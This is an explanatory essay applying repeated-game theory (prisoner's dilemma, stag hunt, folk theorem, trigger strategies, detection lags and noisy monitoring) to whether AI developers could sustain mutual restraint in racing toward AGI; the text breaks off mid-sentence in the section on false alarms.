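# When Repeated Competition Can Sustain Mutual Restraint Between AI Developers

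## Pacing, racing and models played only once

Competition between AI developers is often described as a collective action problem, in which each party follows its own interest and all end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together. The parties are companies and states. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable systems, and their declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. States, above all the United States and China, regulate these companies and worry about what a rival power would do with a decisive lead.

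Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model such a contest as a game played once or as a repeated game, in which the same rivals choose again and again and can respond to what the others did before. Economists use repeated games to explain how competing firms keep prices high without a contract, and political scientists use them to explain restraint between hostile states. More recently, researchers have asked whether AI developers could slow down together in the same way.

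A developer can race, moving as fast as it can, or pace itself, moving more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Pacing might mean delaying a release for further tests, or shifting staff and computing power from capability to safety. People inside the companies describe the choice in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement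 was very hard to get. Both were talking about a case in which the others also slow down, and the difficulty starts when neither can be sure that they will.

### The stage game

The simplest model has two developers and a single round. Each chooses pacing or racing without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table below, the first number is developer 1's payoff and the second is developer 2's.

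| | Developer 2 paces | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both developers pace, each gets a payoff of C = 3, which represents steady progress and time for safety work. If one races while the other paces, the racer gets T = 5 for taking the market or the strategic lead. The one that paced gets S = 0, because it has lost ground and the world is hardly safer. When both race, each gets P = 1, because they stay level but with thinner safety margins. The units are arbitrary, but the order T > C > P > S matters, as does the fact that 3 each is better than the average of 2.5 from taking turns at 5 and 0.

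If developer 2 paces, developer 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If developer 2 races, developer 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Developer 1 does better by racing in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, so does developer 2. The game therefore has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. In this equilibrium both race and each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the research organisation RAND.

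Talking beforehand does not help. Even if two developers promise each other to pace, each still gets 5 instead of 3 by racing while the other paces. Because they play only once, the other has no later chance to punish the broken promise.

### When the lone racer suffers too

The table leaves out the risk that a hasty developer causes a disaster that harms everyone, including itself. Many people who worry about AI therefore don't see racing alone as a clear win. To include this risk, suppose that any racing, by one side or both, ends in disaster with probability q, and that disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 5 × (1 − q), and two racers expect 1 × (1 − q) each. A lone pacer still gets 0.

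Once q passes 0.4, the lone racer's expected payoff drops below 3, and a developer that is confident its rival will pace does best to pace too. At q = 0.5, the four payoffs are C = 3, T = 2.5, P = 0.5 and S = 0. Pacing together is now an equilibrium, but so is racing together, because a developer whose rival races gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by pacing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any one of them can catch a hare alone.

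In a stag hunt, the problem is assurance. A developer has no incentive to race if it is certain its rival will pace, but it may race if it fears the rival won't. With the same numbers, a developer at q = 0.5 should pace only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pace. At q = 0.6, a 29% chance that the rival will pace is enough, while just above q = 0.4 the developer must be almost certain.

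A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, makes this argument against two well-known statements of the opposite view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control arrangement near superintelligence would be unstable, because breaking out of it would be easy and the prize would be enormous. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no guide, because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. According to Ash, a country that held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with, and restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

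The essay replies with a short calculation. It assigns a value of 0 to a world where nobody builds, W to winning the race with a controllable AI, −W to losing it, and some larger loss to disaster. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint when the probability of disaster exceeds W divided by the sum of W and the size of the loss from disaster. If disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, this threshold is Ash's 50%. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not enter the formula, because it only affects what a developer should do when it expects its rival to build. The essay grants that verification and assurance remain the hard part.

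The calculation is right, and it refutes the claim that racing must dominate whatever the risk. It is less clear how well it describes actual developers. One reason is that restraint requires both developers' estimates of q to be above the crossover. In the example with disaster worth 0, a developer that puts q at 0.1 expects 4.5 from racing alone and races whatever its rival does. The rival then does better to race too, however high its own estimate of q, so one confident developer is enough to bring back mutual racing.

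The essay compares building with not building, where nothing happens. Most proposals are for going slower, which may carry a risk of its own, so the relevant risk is the danger that the extra speed adds. If pacing together has a 30% chance of disaster in the example above, racing alone has to carry more than a 58% chance, rather than 40%, before a developer prefers to pace alongside a pacing rival.

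RAND's own model of the AGI race, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), produces the same two games from different assumptions. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Being first is worth more than being second. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first above one half, but if either accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs by a fixed amount. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds that loss, and a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, when it does not.

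Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The expected gain from accelerating alone is then a quarter of the difference of 8, or 2. Acceleration dominates if the shared cost is 1, while mutual restraint is stable if the shared cost is 3. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk alike, and they say a fuller model should include differing perceptions. This is a major limitation, because one confident player can easily upset cooperation in a stag hunt.

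### Races with a single move

A choice between pacing and racing is crude, because developers decide how much safety to give up. A family of models written with AI in mind treats that decision as a matter of degree. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the first of these models, and the others build on it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and a ceiling μ (mu). Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a losing team does not mind who won, and at e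 = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues solve this game under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the easiest case, no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by the same amount in the cases the team would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and where that value exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions.

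When each team knows its own capability only, weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford care, so danger arises mainly when every team happens to be weak. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and what matters is its lead over the second. It keeps just enough safety to make a challenge not worth the runner-up's while, which works out as its lead divided by e, up to full safety. A narrow lead means hardly any precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

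| Teams | Enmity e | Ceiling μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the pattern "the curse of too much information". In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge between two bitter rivals, though the last row shows that the reverse can be true when enmity is lower and skill matters less. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

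*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score is certain to win. A higher score only raises the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. At infinite decisiveness, the model is the same as the earlier one. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more and cutting corners gives less of an advantage. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one set of simulations, this ranking changes at a decisiveness of 6, an abstract figure with no obvious counterpart in real laboratories. Safety also falls further when the loser's carelessness can cause the disaster as well as the winner's, because each state then captures less of the benefit of its own caution.

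The historical cases suggest that information about a rival can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them quickly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4, and accurate knowledge might have calmed the race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, Washington learned that the race was close and began to sprint. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model's cells and fit them only loosely, because in both episodes each government spent years watching and responding to the other's moves.

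In a more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed and the chance of existential catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms go on racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them and they would prefer that there were no race. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

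### Knowing a rival's strength and seeing what it does

In all these models, including RAND's basic game, everyone moves once and at the same time, so no developer can see a rival cut its safety budget and respond. A developer also cannot threaten to speed up if another does, or offer to stay slow as long as the others do, because the game has no later move in which to carry out the threat or keep the promise. Fudenberg and Koh note that because the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is static, questions of observability and dynamic coordination "do not arise".

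In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process as a possible refinement of their model. They also motivate their equilibrium with a story in which each team lowers its safety slightly, then slightly more, in response to the others. The story only illustrates how teams reach the equilibrium, and the model does not allow the opposite sequence, in which a team sees a rival slow down and slows down in turn.

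Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest to modeling reciprocity. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower and safer course leads its rivals to slow down too. But a firm either has the power to commit from the start or lacks it, and nothing its rivals might do afterwards gives it a reason to keep its word.

The finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous concerns knowledge of capability, meaning how strong each team is before it chooses. It does not concern knowledge of conduct, such as whether a team ran the tests it said it would run or quietly moved its safety staff to the next training run. Even when all capabilities are public, the teams in the model see nothing of each other's conduct until the race is over. The finding is therefore no evidence that watching conduct would do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this point in their conclusion,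 noting that information plays "a different role" once agreements are possible and states can make their behaviour depend on one another's.

In practice, information about a rival's conduct tends to come with information about its capabilities. A newly released model shows how strong its developer is and gives some indication of how fast that developer has been moving. An inspector who confirms that a training run stayed within agreed limits will probably also learn a good deal about what the laboratory could do if it exceeded them. A measure that exposes cheating may therefore also show two close rivals how close they are, which is the situation in which the static models predict the most corner-cutting. In principle, neither effect cancels the other, and which is larger depends on whether the rivals will have later opportunities to respond to what they observe.

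### Playing more than once

In a repeated game, the same players face the stage game round after round, and before each new round they learn something about what happened in the earlier ones. A strategy is then a rule that specifies a choice for every possible history, such as "pace, unless the other raced last time".

Players usually value a payoff next year less than the same payoff today. Discounting represents this with a number δ (delta) between 0 and 1, the weight a player gives the next round relative to the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. This weight can reflect impatience, the chance that no next round will come, or both.

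A player using a trigger strategy paces until it sees a rival race, then races for a set time or, under the grim trigger, for ever. Against an opponent playing the grim trigger, a developer that keeps pacing gets 3 in every round, while one that races gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cheating therefore gains 2 today and loses 2 in each later round, which leaves the developer worse off if δ, its patience, is above an exact threshold. The threat is also credible, because if both sides expect racing after a breach, racing is each side's best choice in every later round.

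Tacit restraint is mutual pacing that rests on expectations of this sort rather than on a binding agreement. The folk theorem, a central result about repeated games, shows that patient enough players can sustain it in equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues point out that this requires the players not to know which round is the last. If they know, they will race in that round, since nothing comes after it. They then have no reason to pace in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

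AI development resembles a repeated game in some respects, since developers make new decisions about each training run, release and budget with some knowledge of what rivals did last time. But Abraham and colleagues note that AGI, as they define it, arrives once and ends the contest. They model this by giving every round a fixed chance of being the one in which AGI arrives, while other models of races over time handle it differently. The practical worry is that a developer could gain a decisive lead in the same round in which it abandons restraint. By the time its rivals speed up in response, this punishment may no longer harm it.

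## The folk theorem and how patient rivals must be

Game theorists knew in the 1950s that repetition can make cooperation stable, but nobody had published a proof, so they came to call the result the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) gives the usual modern version. If the same players repeat a stage game with no fixed end and discount the future little enough, any feasible and individually rational payoffs can be their average payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' after every possible history, including one in which somebody has just cheated. This rules out threats that a player would rather not carry out when the time came.

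Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them by some mixture of the stage game's outcomes. In the pacing game of the previous section, 3 each is feasible. So is an average of 4 for developer 1 and 1.5 for developer 2, which they get by alternating between rounds in which both pace and rounds in which only developer 1 races. An average of 4 each is not feasible, because no outcome gives them more than 6 in total.

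A payoff is individually rational if it is higher than what a player can secure when its rivals act to minimize its payoff. A developer that always races gets at least 1 per round, and a rival that always races can hold it to 1, so any average payoff above 1 is individually rational. Both conditions are necessary, since no player will forever accept less than it could secure alone. Abreu and colleagues find it surprising that the two conditions are also nearly sufficient.

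### From simple punishments to the worst ones

In the oldest version of the theorem, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, the other players respond to any breach by holding the cheater to its minimum payoff forever. Doing so may hurt them too, which would give them a reason to stop.

In 1971 the economist James Friedman found a simple way round the problem. After a breach, everyone goes back to the equilibrium of the stage game and stays there. Each player is then making its best reply to the others, so nobody gains by abandoning the punishment. The method supports only outcomes that give every player more than the stage-game equilibrium does.

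Fudenberg and Maskin made harsher punishments credible too. With two players, each holds the other to its minimum payoff for a set number of rounds, then both return to cooperating. If either departs from the plan during the punishment, the punishment restarts. With three or more players, this joint punishment may be impossible, so the players who punished get a small reward afterwards. This requires that players' payoffs can vary separately. If all players always receive the same payoff, nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the cheater, and the theorem can fail however patient the players are.

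Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, then showed that players need only one punishment for each player, the equilibrium that is worst for that player, whether the offence is large or small. If the cheater deviates from the punishment, they restart it.

In the pacing game, Friedman's punishment is the harshest available, because mutual racing is the only equilibrium of the stage game and also gives each developer the lowest payoff its rival can impose. The later results would matter if rivals could do more to a cheater than race against it, for instance if a state could cut off the cheater's supply of chips.

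### The patience threshold

Suppose both developers play the grim trigger. A developer that keeps pacing gets C in every round. Each round counts for δ times as much as the one before it, so the total is

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

If the developer races now, it gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the threshold:

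δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At 0.5, pacing and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.9, pacing is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.4, pacing is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the developer cheats.

We only need to check whether a developer gains by cheating now, because once the other side races for ever, the best reply is to race too. A developer that plans to cheat later will face the same calculation when that round comes. Fudenberg and Maskin use a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold to show how abrupt the change is. When the discount factor is below one half, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, but at one half lasting cooperation becomes possible, along with many other outcomes.

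Other arrangements have thresholds of their own. In each row below, the punishment for a breach is racing for ever.

| Arrangement | Average payoffs | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace in every round | 3 and 3 | 0.50 |
| The two take turns to race alone | about 2.5 each | 0.25 |
| Both pace in one round, developer 1 races alone in the next, and so on | about 4 and 1.5 | 0.84 |

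The lopsided deal needs the most patience because developer 2 gets only a little more from it than from open racing, and so has little to lose by cheating. Taking turns needs less patience than joint pacing because the developer whose turn it is to race gains nothing by cheating, and the other gains only 1. But one developer is always racing, which defeats much of the purpose of restraint.

Punishment can also be temporary. If both developers race for a few rounds after a breach and then go back to pacing, the cheater gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round is never enough to deter cheating, because the equal loss comes later than the gain. Two rounds are enough when δ is at least 0.62, and three when it is at least 0.54. Patient rivals therefore lose little by forgiving, which matters if they sometimes punish by mistake.

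### What δ stands for

The discount factor δ depends on the length of a round as well as on impatience and the chance that the contest will end. The effective discount rate r is the ordinary yearly discount rate plus the yearly rate at which the contest may end for outside reasons. If a round lasts L years, then δ = e^(−rL). At an ending rate of 0.5 a year, the contest lasts two years on average and has a 39% chance of ending in the first year. At a rate of 1 a year, those figures are one year and 63%.

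With an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, the results are:

| Ending rate per year | r | δ with one-year rounds | δ with three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

If each round lasts a year, joint pacing is easy to sustain when the contest has no end in sight, barely sustainable when developers expect it to last two years, and unsustainable when they expect it to last one. The threshold is an expected duration of about 20 months. Ordinary impatience has little effect on this threshold, which would still be about 17 months with no yearly discounting. The outcome depends mainly on how soon developers believe the contest will end. A company with long-sighted owners will act like an impatient one if it expects AGI within the year.

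The table's last column shows the opposite. A round is how long a developer can race before the others respond, and it can be any length. If rivals respond within three months, joint pacing is an equilibrium even when the contest is expected to last only one year. Slower detection lengthens the round, so it makes restraint harder to sustain, as impatience does.

Rivals may also differ in patience. In the pacing game, each developer has to clear the threshold for itself, so one impatient developer is enough to break the arrangement. By contrast, Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, found that firms competing on price can collude if their average discount factor is high enough. Those firms can shift market share among themselves over time, so a patient firm can in principle offer an impatient one more of the market early on. Developers that pace have no equally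 simple way to share the gains. Changes in patience over time also matter. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, showed that collusive prices and profits rise with the level of the discount factor but fall with its volatility. If that carries over, sharp swings in developers' expectations about AGI would make restraint harder even when the average expectation stayed the same.

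### When the stakes change

The threshold above assumes equal stakes in every round. If every payoff grows by a factor g from one round to the next, gδ replaces δ in the condition. When the market doubles every year, a δ of 0.33 has the effect of 0.67, and joint pacing is stable again. If the stakes halve each year, a δ of 0.90 has the effect of 0.45, and joint pacing fails. Growth helps sustain restraint because the punishment falls on later, larger rounds.

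A large prize today makes restraint harder to sustain. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that keep prices high through the threat of a price war while demand rises and falls. The gain from undercutting rivals depends on demand today, whereas the cost of the price war depends on expected demand later, so cheating is most tempting in a boom.

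The same calculation applies to the pacing game. If the stakes in this round alone are m times the usual ones, a cheating developer gains 2m now and loses 2 in every later round, so pacing holds only while m is no more than δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, pacing can hold in a round with up to nine times the usual stakes, but at δ = 0.55 the limit is only about 1.2 times. A round in which a developer thinks a breakthrough is within reach could easily have higher stakes than that.

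*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, a 1984 working paper by Rotemberg and Saloner, describes firms that keep colluding in a boom by lowering their price until undercutting it no longer pays. It also considers firms that can only choose between the full monopoly price and open competition. Their collusion collapses whenever demand is high, and because everyone expects these collapses, the expected future profits from colluding fall and collusion fails at lower levels of demand too. Developers that can only keep their restraint in full or abandon it are in a similar position. Those that can loosen it a little when defecting is especially tempting, say by shortening a testing period instead of dropping it, have a better chance of keeping the rest.

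A known last round is the extreme case of a shrinking future, and in the prisoner's dilemma it rules out cooperation from the first round. Cooperation also fails from the start if everyone expects developers to race after a certain date regardless of what happens before then, even if the contest continues past that date.

Cooperation does not always unravel when a game has a fixed end. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that it can last through most of a long game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy", meaning committed to cooperating and to punishing breaches even when this is against its interest. The weakness of the argument is that a suitable choice of craziness can support almost any outcome. A stag hunt does not need this assumption. If each developer thinks racing is dangerous enough, pacing together is an equilibrium even in the last round, so the unravelling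 does not start.

### Whether rivals would carry out the threat

In the pacing game, a developer that slowed down because it feared a disaster would still speed up again to punish a rival, because racing is the better reply to a rival that races. The threat is credible as long as P is greater than S, which can hold even when the developers share the danger. In the previous section's example, setting the disaster risk q at 0.3 gives T = 3.5, P = 0.7 and S = 0. The threshold drops to 0.18, because racing alone is less attractive and racing together is worse.

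The threat to race for ever fails if a second racer adds a lot of danger and the developer left behind still gets something. Suppose a lone pacer gets 0.8 if the world avoids disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30% with one racer and 50% with two. Pacing against a racer is worth 0.56 and joining the race 0.5, so a developer that had made the threat would back down. A rival that foresaw this would race and get 3.5 instead of 3.

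Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player proof covers this case. After a breach, both developers race for one round and then return to pacing. If either holds back during the punishment round, they repeat it. The cheater gains 0.5 and loses 2.5 a round later, so the scheme works at any δ above 0.2. A developer that held back during the punishment would gain 0.06 but delay the return to pacing.

It is hard to imagine a laboratory accepting a 50% risk of disaster to keep up a convention. The calculation also makes the scheme look better than it is, because it counts the danger only in the round when the punishment happens. A real disaster would take away every later round as well, which makes punishing even less attractive.

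Talking raises a different problem. Under the grim trigger, a breach leaves both developers with 1 per round forever, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the breach and return to 3. But if a cheater expects this, the threat no longer deters it. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) asked which equilibria survive when players can renegotiate after every round. They argued that, at a minimum, an equilibrium should never lead to a situation that is worse for both players than another situation the same equilibrium allows.

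In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation passes this test if the punishment hurts only the cheater. For a set number of rounds, the cheater cooperates while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. In the pacing game, the cheater slows down alone while its rival catches up. The rival gets 5 a round, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The cheater submits because refusing would restart the punishment. Two such rounds are enough when δ is at least 0.58, so protection against renegotiation requires only slightly more patience than the grim trigger, which needs a δ of at least 0.5.

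Farrell and Maskin's result is more restrictive in other games. When two firms compete on price, each must receive almost a third of the profits for full collusion to survive renegotiation. Their analysis covers only two players, and AI has more than two serious developers. The penance also requires the cheater to give up its lead voluntarily, and it can work only if a rival can close that lead.

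### Capability that accumulates

In the sums so far, racing may provoke a response, but it never changes the payoffs on offer in later rounds. AI developers build on what they have, so a developer that races for a year starts the following year with better models, more revenue and perhaps AI systems that speed up its own research. The punishment then begins from a different position. Suppose that racing alone for one round brings, with probability w, a lead so large that the racer gets 5 in every later round whatever its rivals do. Otherwise both race for ever and get 1. The patience needed for joint pacing becomes

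δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − w).

The threshold is 0.67 at w = 0.25 and 0.83 at w = 0.4. Once w reaches 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because a patient developer cares about the permanent prize as much as about the permanent punishment.

Economists study such situations as stochastic games, in which payoffs depend on a state that the players' choices can change. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to many of them. The crucial condition is irreducibility, which Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) explain in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. It requires that no single player can stop the game from moving between states, so the others can always ensure that today's state has little effect on the distant future. If some changes to the state are irreversible, one breach can permanently change the payoffs every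 player can achieve, and the theorem may fail.

How well AI fits the condition depends on which state matters. Capability rarely falls, but the gap between two developers can widen, and it can narrow when the laggard hires staff, copies published methods or buys more chips. Fudenberg and Yamamoto mention a reversible model of this kind, in which a firm gains know-how with each sale and loses some through organisational forgetting. If developers' payoffs depend mainly on the gap, the folk theorem may still hold. If an AGI would settle the contest, the game has a state that nobody can leave, and the theorem does not guarantee that restraint can be sustained.

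Patience can even undermine restraint. Dutta (1995), in *Collusion, Discounting and Dynamic-Games*, showed that when the state of the game changes, there is no direct link between patience and the ability to sustain efficient outcomes. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, models firms that can go bankrupt and leave the market for good. Their financial strength varies randomly, and stronger firms are more likely to survive a price war. If no new firm can enter and the firms are patient, every equilibrium begins with a price war that lasts until at most one firm remains. The leading firm attacks at once because it may later lose its lead. Some impatience can help collusion, since an impatient firm cares more about the profits it would lose in the fight. The closest parallel in AI would be a leading developer that expects to lose its lead and can use it to shut its rivals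 out for good.

Quick responses offset part of this. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, proved a folk theorem for games in which rounds become very short while the yearly discount rate and the speed at which the state changes stay fixed. The pacing game behaves similarly. Suppose a lone racer has a 40% chance of gaining a permanent lead in a year, and the contest should last two years on average. If rivals take a year to respond, joint pacing needs a δ of 0.83 per round and the developers' δ is only 0.55, so pacing is unstable. If they take three months, the chance of a permanent lead falls to 12% per round, the threshold falls to 0.57, and the developers' δ rises to 0.86, so joint pacing can be sustained.

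### Racing for ever is an equilibrium too

Even when every condition holds, the folk theorem only establishes that restraint is possible. Modica (2025) proves in *notes for repeated games* that repeating the stage game's equilibrium forever is also always a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If a rival will race in every round whatever happens, a developer's choice today has no effect on what the rival does later, so its best choice is to race. This holds at δ = 0.99 as well as at 0.1. Rotemberg and Saloner note that permanent competition is always an equilibrium among their firms, and they choose to study the most profitable equilibrium.

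Patience makes mutual restraint less risky to try. Suppose a developer must choose between playing the grim trigger and racing regardless, and believes its rival is doing one or the other. At δ = 0.9, the grim trigger is the better choice if there is at least a 6% chance that the rival is playing it too. At δ = 0.55, that chance must be at least 69%. Unlike the grim-trigger threshold, these minimum chances depend on S, the payoff of a lone pacer, because the developer may spend a round as the only one that slowed down.

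The economist Franklin Fisher objected that the folk theorem shows only that costs and demand are not enough to determine what firms will do. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium players will reach, though laboratory experiments give some evidence of how people choose among equilibria. Developers that are racing today may be too impatient for restraint, or they may be patient enough but expect one another to race.

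## Slow detection and noisy evidence

The grim trigger works in the previous section because at the end of every round each developer learns exactly what its rival did. Real developers find out late, and the evidence is often ambiguous. A rival's new model may be surprisingly strong because the rival has been racing or because its researchers had a good idea.

### The longest lag that still deters

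The detection lag is the time between a rival starting to race and others learning of it. Suppose a developer races in secret for L years and earns T a year. Then the other developer finds out, and both race from that point on for P a year. At the effective discount rate r, those L years act as one long round with a discount factor of e^(−rL), so the grim-trigger condition of the previous section becomes

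e^(−rL) ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is 0.5 at the usual payoffs, so the lag L can be at most (ln 2)/r, or about 0.69/r years. L also includes the time the rival takes to speed up after it learns of the breach.

The formula assumes that a cheater loses its advantage as soon as others respond. More likely it keeps some of it, such as better models or more customers. Suppose this lasting lead adds k a year to the cheater's payoff after detection. The denominator then shrinks from T − P to T − P − k, and the longest tolerable lags are these:

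| Effective discount rate r | No lasting lead | Lead worth 1 a year | Lead worth 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 months | 49 months | none |
| 0.6 | 13.9 months | 8.1 months | none |
| 1.1 | 7.6 months | 4.4 months | none |

The last column contains no number because a cheater with a lead worth 2 a year gets 3 a year even while its rival punishes it. It got the same amount from pacing, so it loses nothing by cheating, and neither instant detection nor greater patience would deter it.

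Leads that fade are less damaging. If a lead worth 2 a year at the moment of detection loses value at a rate of 1 a year, so that about a third remains after twelve months, the limit is 9.7 months at r = 0.6 and 4.2 months at r = 1.1. How long a lead lasts after rivals respond can therefore matter as much as how quickly they respond.

Restraint is also easier to sustain when a cheater cannot predict the detection lag. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same every month and cheating gives no lasting lead. Restraint then holds if the average lag is at most 1/r, which is 20 months at r = 0.6 and about 11 at r = 1.1. These limits are longer than those for a fixed lag because, with discounting, the chance of early discovery hurts a cheater more than the equal chance of late discovery helps it. Inspections at random dates therefore deter cheating better than inspections at the same average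 interval on a published schedule.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

So far, information about rivals' actions has arrived late but has always been correct. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, examined what happens when it may be wrong. In their model, firms selling an identical product limit output to keep its price high. All firms see the market price, but none can observe the others' output or the level of demand. The price falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak, so it is a noisy signal of overproduction. Monitoring is public because all firms see the same signal.

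The firms settle on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then holds back output again. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, so a low price can only mean weak demand. The firms still return to competition, because if they let the low price pass, each would have a reason to overproduce from then on, with no risk in doing so.

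Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. In this model price wars help sustain collusion, though economists had often taken them as a sign that it was failing. By the same logic, an observer who saw AI developers pace for a year, race for a few months and then pace again could not tell from the pattern alone whether anyone had cheated.

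The firms also do best to hold back somewhat less than a monopolist would, because this weakens the temptation to cheat, so fewer and shorter price wars are needed to deter it. For developers, this favours moderate slowing over the greatest slowing they would like. Firms could in principle arrive at such a scheme without talking, but it is complicated and needs close coordination, so Green and Porter found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement.

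The pacing game shows what false alarms cost. Suppose that after each round all developers see whether an alarm has gone off. Its probability is f if both paced and q if one raced. Under the grim trigger, an alarm starts racing for ever. Each round of joint pacing is worth 2 more than a round of joint racing, and pacing survives a round with probability 1 − f, so the extra value of continued restraint is

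2/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

A cheater gains 2 now and raises the chance of losing this extra value by q − f. Pacing is the better choice when 2 is no more than δ(q − f) times the extra value, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

With perfect evidence (q = 1 and f = 0), the threshold for δ is the usual 0.5. If the alarm catches 80% of cheating (q = 0.8) and goes off in 10% of honest rounds (f = 0.1), the threshold rises to 0.625. If q is no more than twice f, the threshold is 1 or higher, so restraint fails however patient the developers are.

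Clearing the threshold does not make the arrangement a good one. With a false alarm in one round out of ten, restraint collapses for good after ten rounds on average. At δ = 0.9, the average value of pacing falls from 3 to about 2.05. A temporary punishment preserves much more:

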